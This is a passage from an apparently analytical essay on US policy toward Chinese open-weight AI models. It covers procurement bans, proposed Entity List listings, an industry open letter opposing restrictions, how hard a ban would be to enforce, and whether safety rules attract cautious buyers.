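The Stimson Center would put more effort into defences, such as fixing software flaws faster, and less into restricting access. Fixing a flaw protects against attacks that use it, whichever model the attacker has. If defences halved all three harm values, the break-even share would stay the same but total harm would halve. The centre complains that the Trump administration instead proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. Defences take time to build, though, and a temporary restriction can provide some of that time.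 The centre accepts that this may have happened with Anthropic's Mythos.

### Limits on Chinese models

Governments first restricted DeepSeek on their own equipment. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia banned its app from state devices, and Australia and Taiwan excluded it from government systems. These bans address the concern that an app could send official data to China, but they do not stop private companies from running DeepSeek's weights.

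The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would generally bar federal agencies from buying or using AI developed by companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. A federal council would keep a public list of such AI. Because the ban depends on who developed the AI, not where the data is stored, it could apply to Chinese weights on an American server. Products such as Harvey's Kimi-based legal model would be harder to classify.

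The Trump administration has also considered several measures that would affect private companies.

| Measure | Likely effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Suppliers need a licence to deal with a named developer | A panel approved DeepSeek's listing in 2025, but the government had not listed it by October 2026 |
| Security advisory | Companies hesitate to use Chinese models | Officials dropped the plan in 2025 |
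| Order on hosting | Hosts guarantee security and accept liability | Officials dropped the plan in 2025 |
| Supply-chain rules | The Commerce Department restricts Chinese open models | Officials dropped the draft rules |

The Entity List restricts what others can supply to a company, so a listing would affect a hosting contract with Moonshot more directly than it would affect someone who downloads a model file. A panel approved adding DeepSeek and over 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration held back because it was wary of raising tensions with China, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

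Kimi K3 revived the dispute in July 2026. Axios reported on July 20 that support for a ban was growing again inside the administration, partly because some officials who had blocked the earlier plans had left. Supporters worried about hacking, hidden weaknesses in Chinese models and the theft of American technology.

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. One of Axios' sources said that every three to five months, these companies or their allies had proposed banning open-source models. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

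On July 24, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and 22 other organisations published an open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models (NVIDIA, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*). They accepted that unlawful copying of closed models was a legitimate concern but asked for narrower legal remedies. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, reports that they also warned that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems.

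That warning makes sense for a law that restricts all open-weight models, because American companies would stop publishing weights and people would continue to download Chinese ones. It is a much weaker argument against a law that restricts only Chinese models, which would give users a reason to choose an American alternative.

The signatories also had commercial interests. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Microsoft does, however, resell OpenAI's models, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models of every kind. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by August 2, including Amazon and OpenAI. OpenAI's signature does not fit well with Sacks's accusation, but a company can support open weights in general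 and still want limits on its Chinese rivals.

The White House supported open-weight models and ordinary distillation but condemned large-scale, covert copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for Chinese companies that engaged in such copying. In August, a voluntary framework for testing frontier models followed, covering only closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly did not restrict open models after their release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, said this could help Chinese open-source companies.

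By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou describes an approach that relies on technical defences, bans on government purchases and competition from American open models.

A full ban would be hard to enforce because people can copy downloaded weights, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes. Large companies and hosts would probably comply, since they have lawyers and public reputations, but criminals probably wouldn't. The ban would therefore do little about deliberate misuse, though it would reduce accidents and hijackings among ordinary users if they moved to safer models. It could also deprive defenders of useful tools, such as the copy of GLM-5.2 that helped Hugging Face investigate its break-in.

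A ban on Chinese models would be costly for American companies, because most of the cheap open-weight models they pay for are Chinese. Michele Catasta of Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, told Fortune that a ban would set an awful precedent (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). A milder rule could restrict Chinese models only in sensitive work, such as running power stations, and leave start-ups free to use them for email.

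### Safety rules as a selling point

Rules can also attract users to the models they cover, if cautious buyers such as banks and hospitals value evidence of testing. Taboga counts contractual trust among the advantages that protect established American developers even when someone publishes a similar model for free.

In the first example, a user who leaves the covered model adds 14 units of harm, the difference between 6 and 20, and a user who moves the other way removes 14. One hospital that chooses a covered model because of its audits would therefore offset one start-up that leaves one because of its price, if both used AI the same amount and with the same risks.

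There is still little evidence for this attraction. Covered developers gained a larger share of American companies' spending in the year that SB 53 took effect, but their models also improved. A better test would compare banks and hospitals with less regulated businesses before and after a law takes effect. The attraction would also depend on the law's details, since a buyer would learn less from a safety framework that a developer wrote for itself than from an independent inspector's certificate.

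Chinese developers may want the same customers. The American cloud companies that discussed hosting Kimi K3 with Moonshot, for example, could require safety tests before agreeing. Chinese developers already go through review before release, and had filed more than 700 models with their government by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. China's reviews are mostly about the content of a model's answers, so the tests would have to cover other dangers. An American hospital, for instance, would want to know whether a hostile email could make the model send out patients' records.
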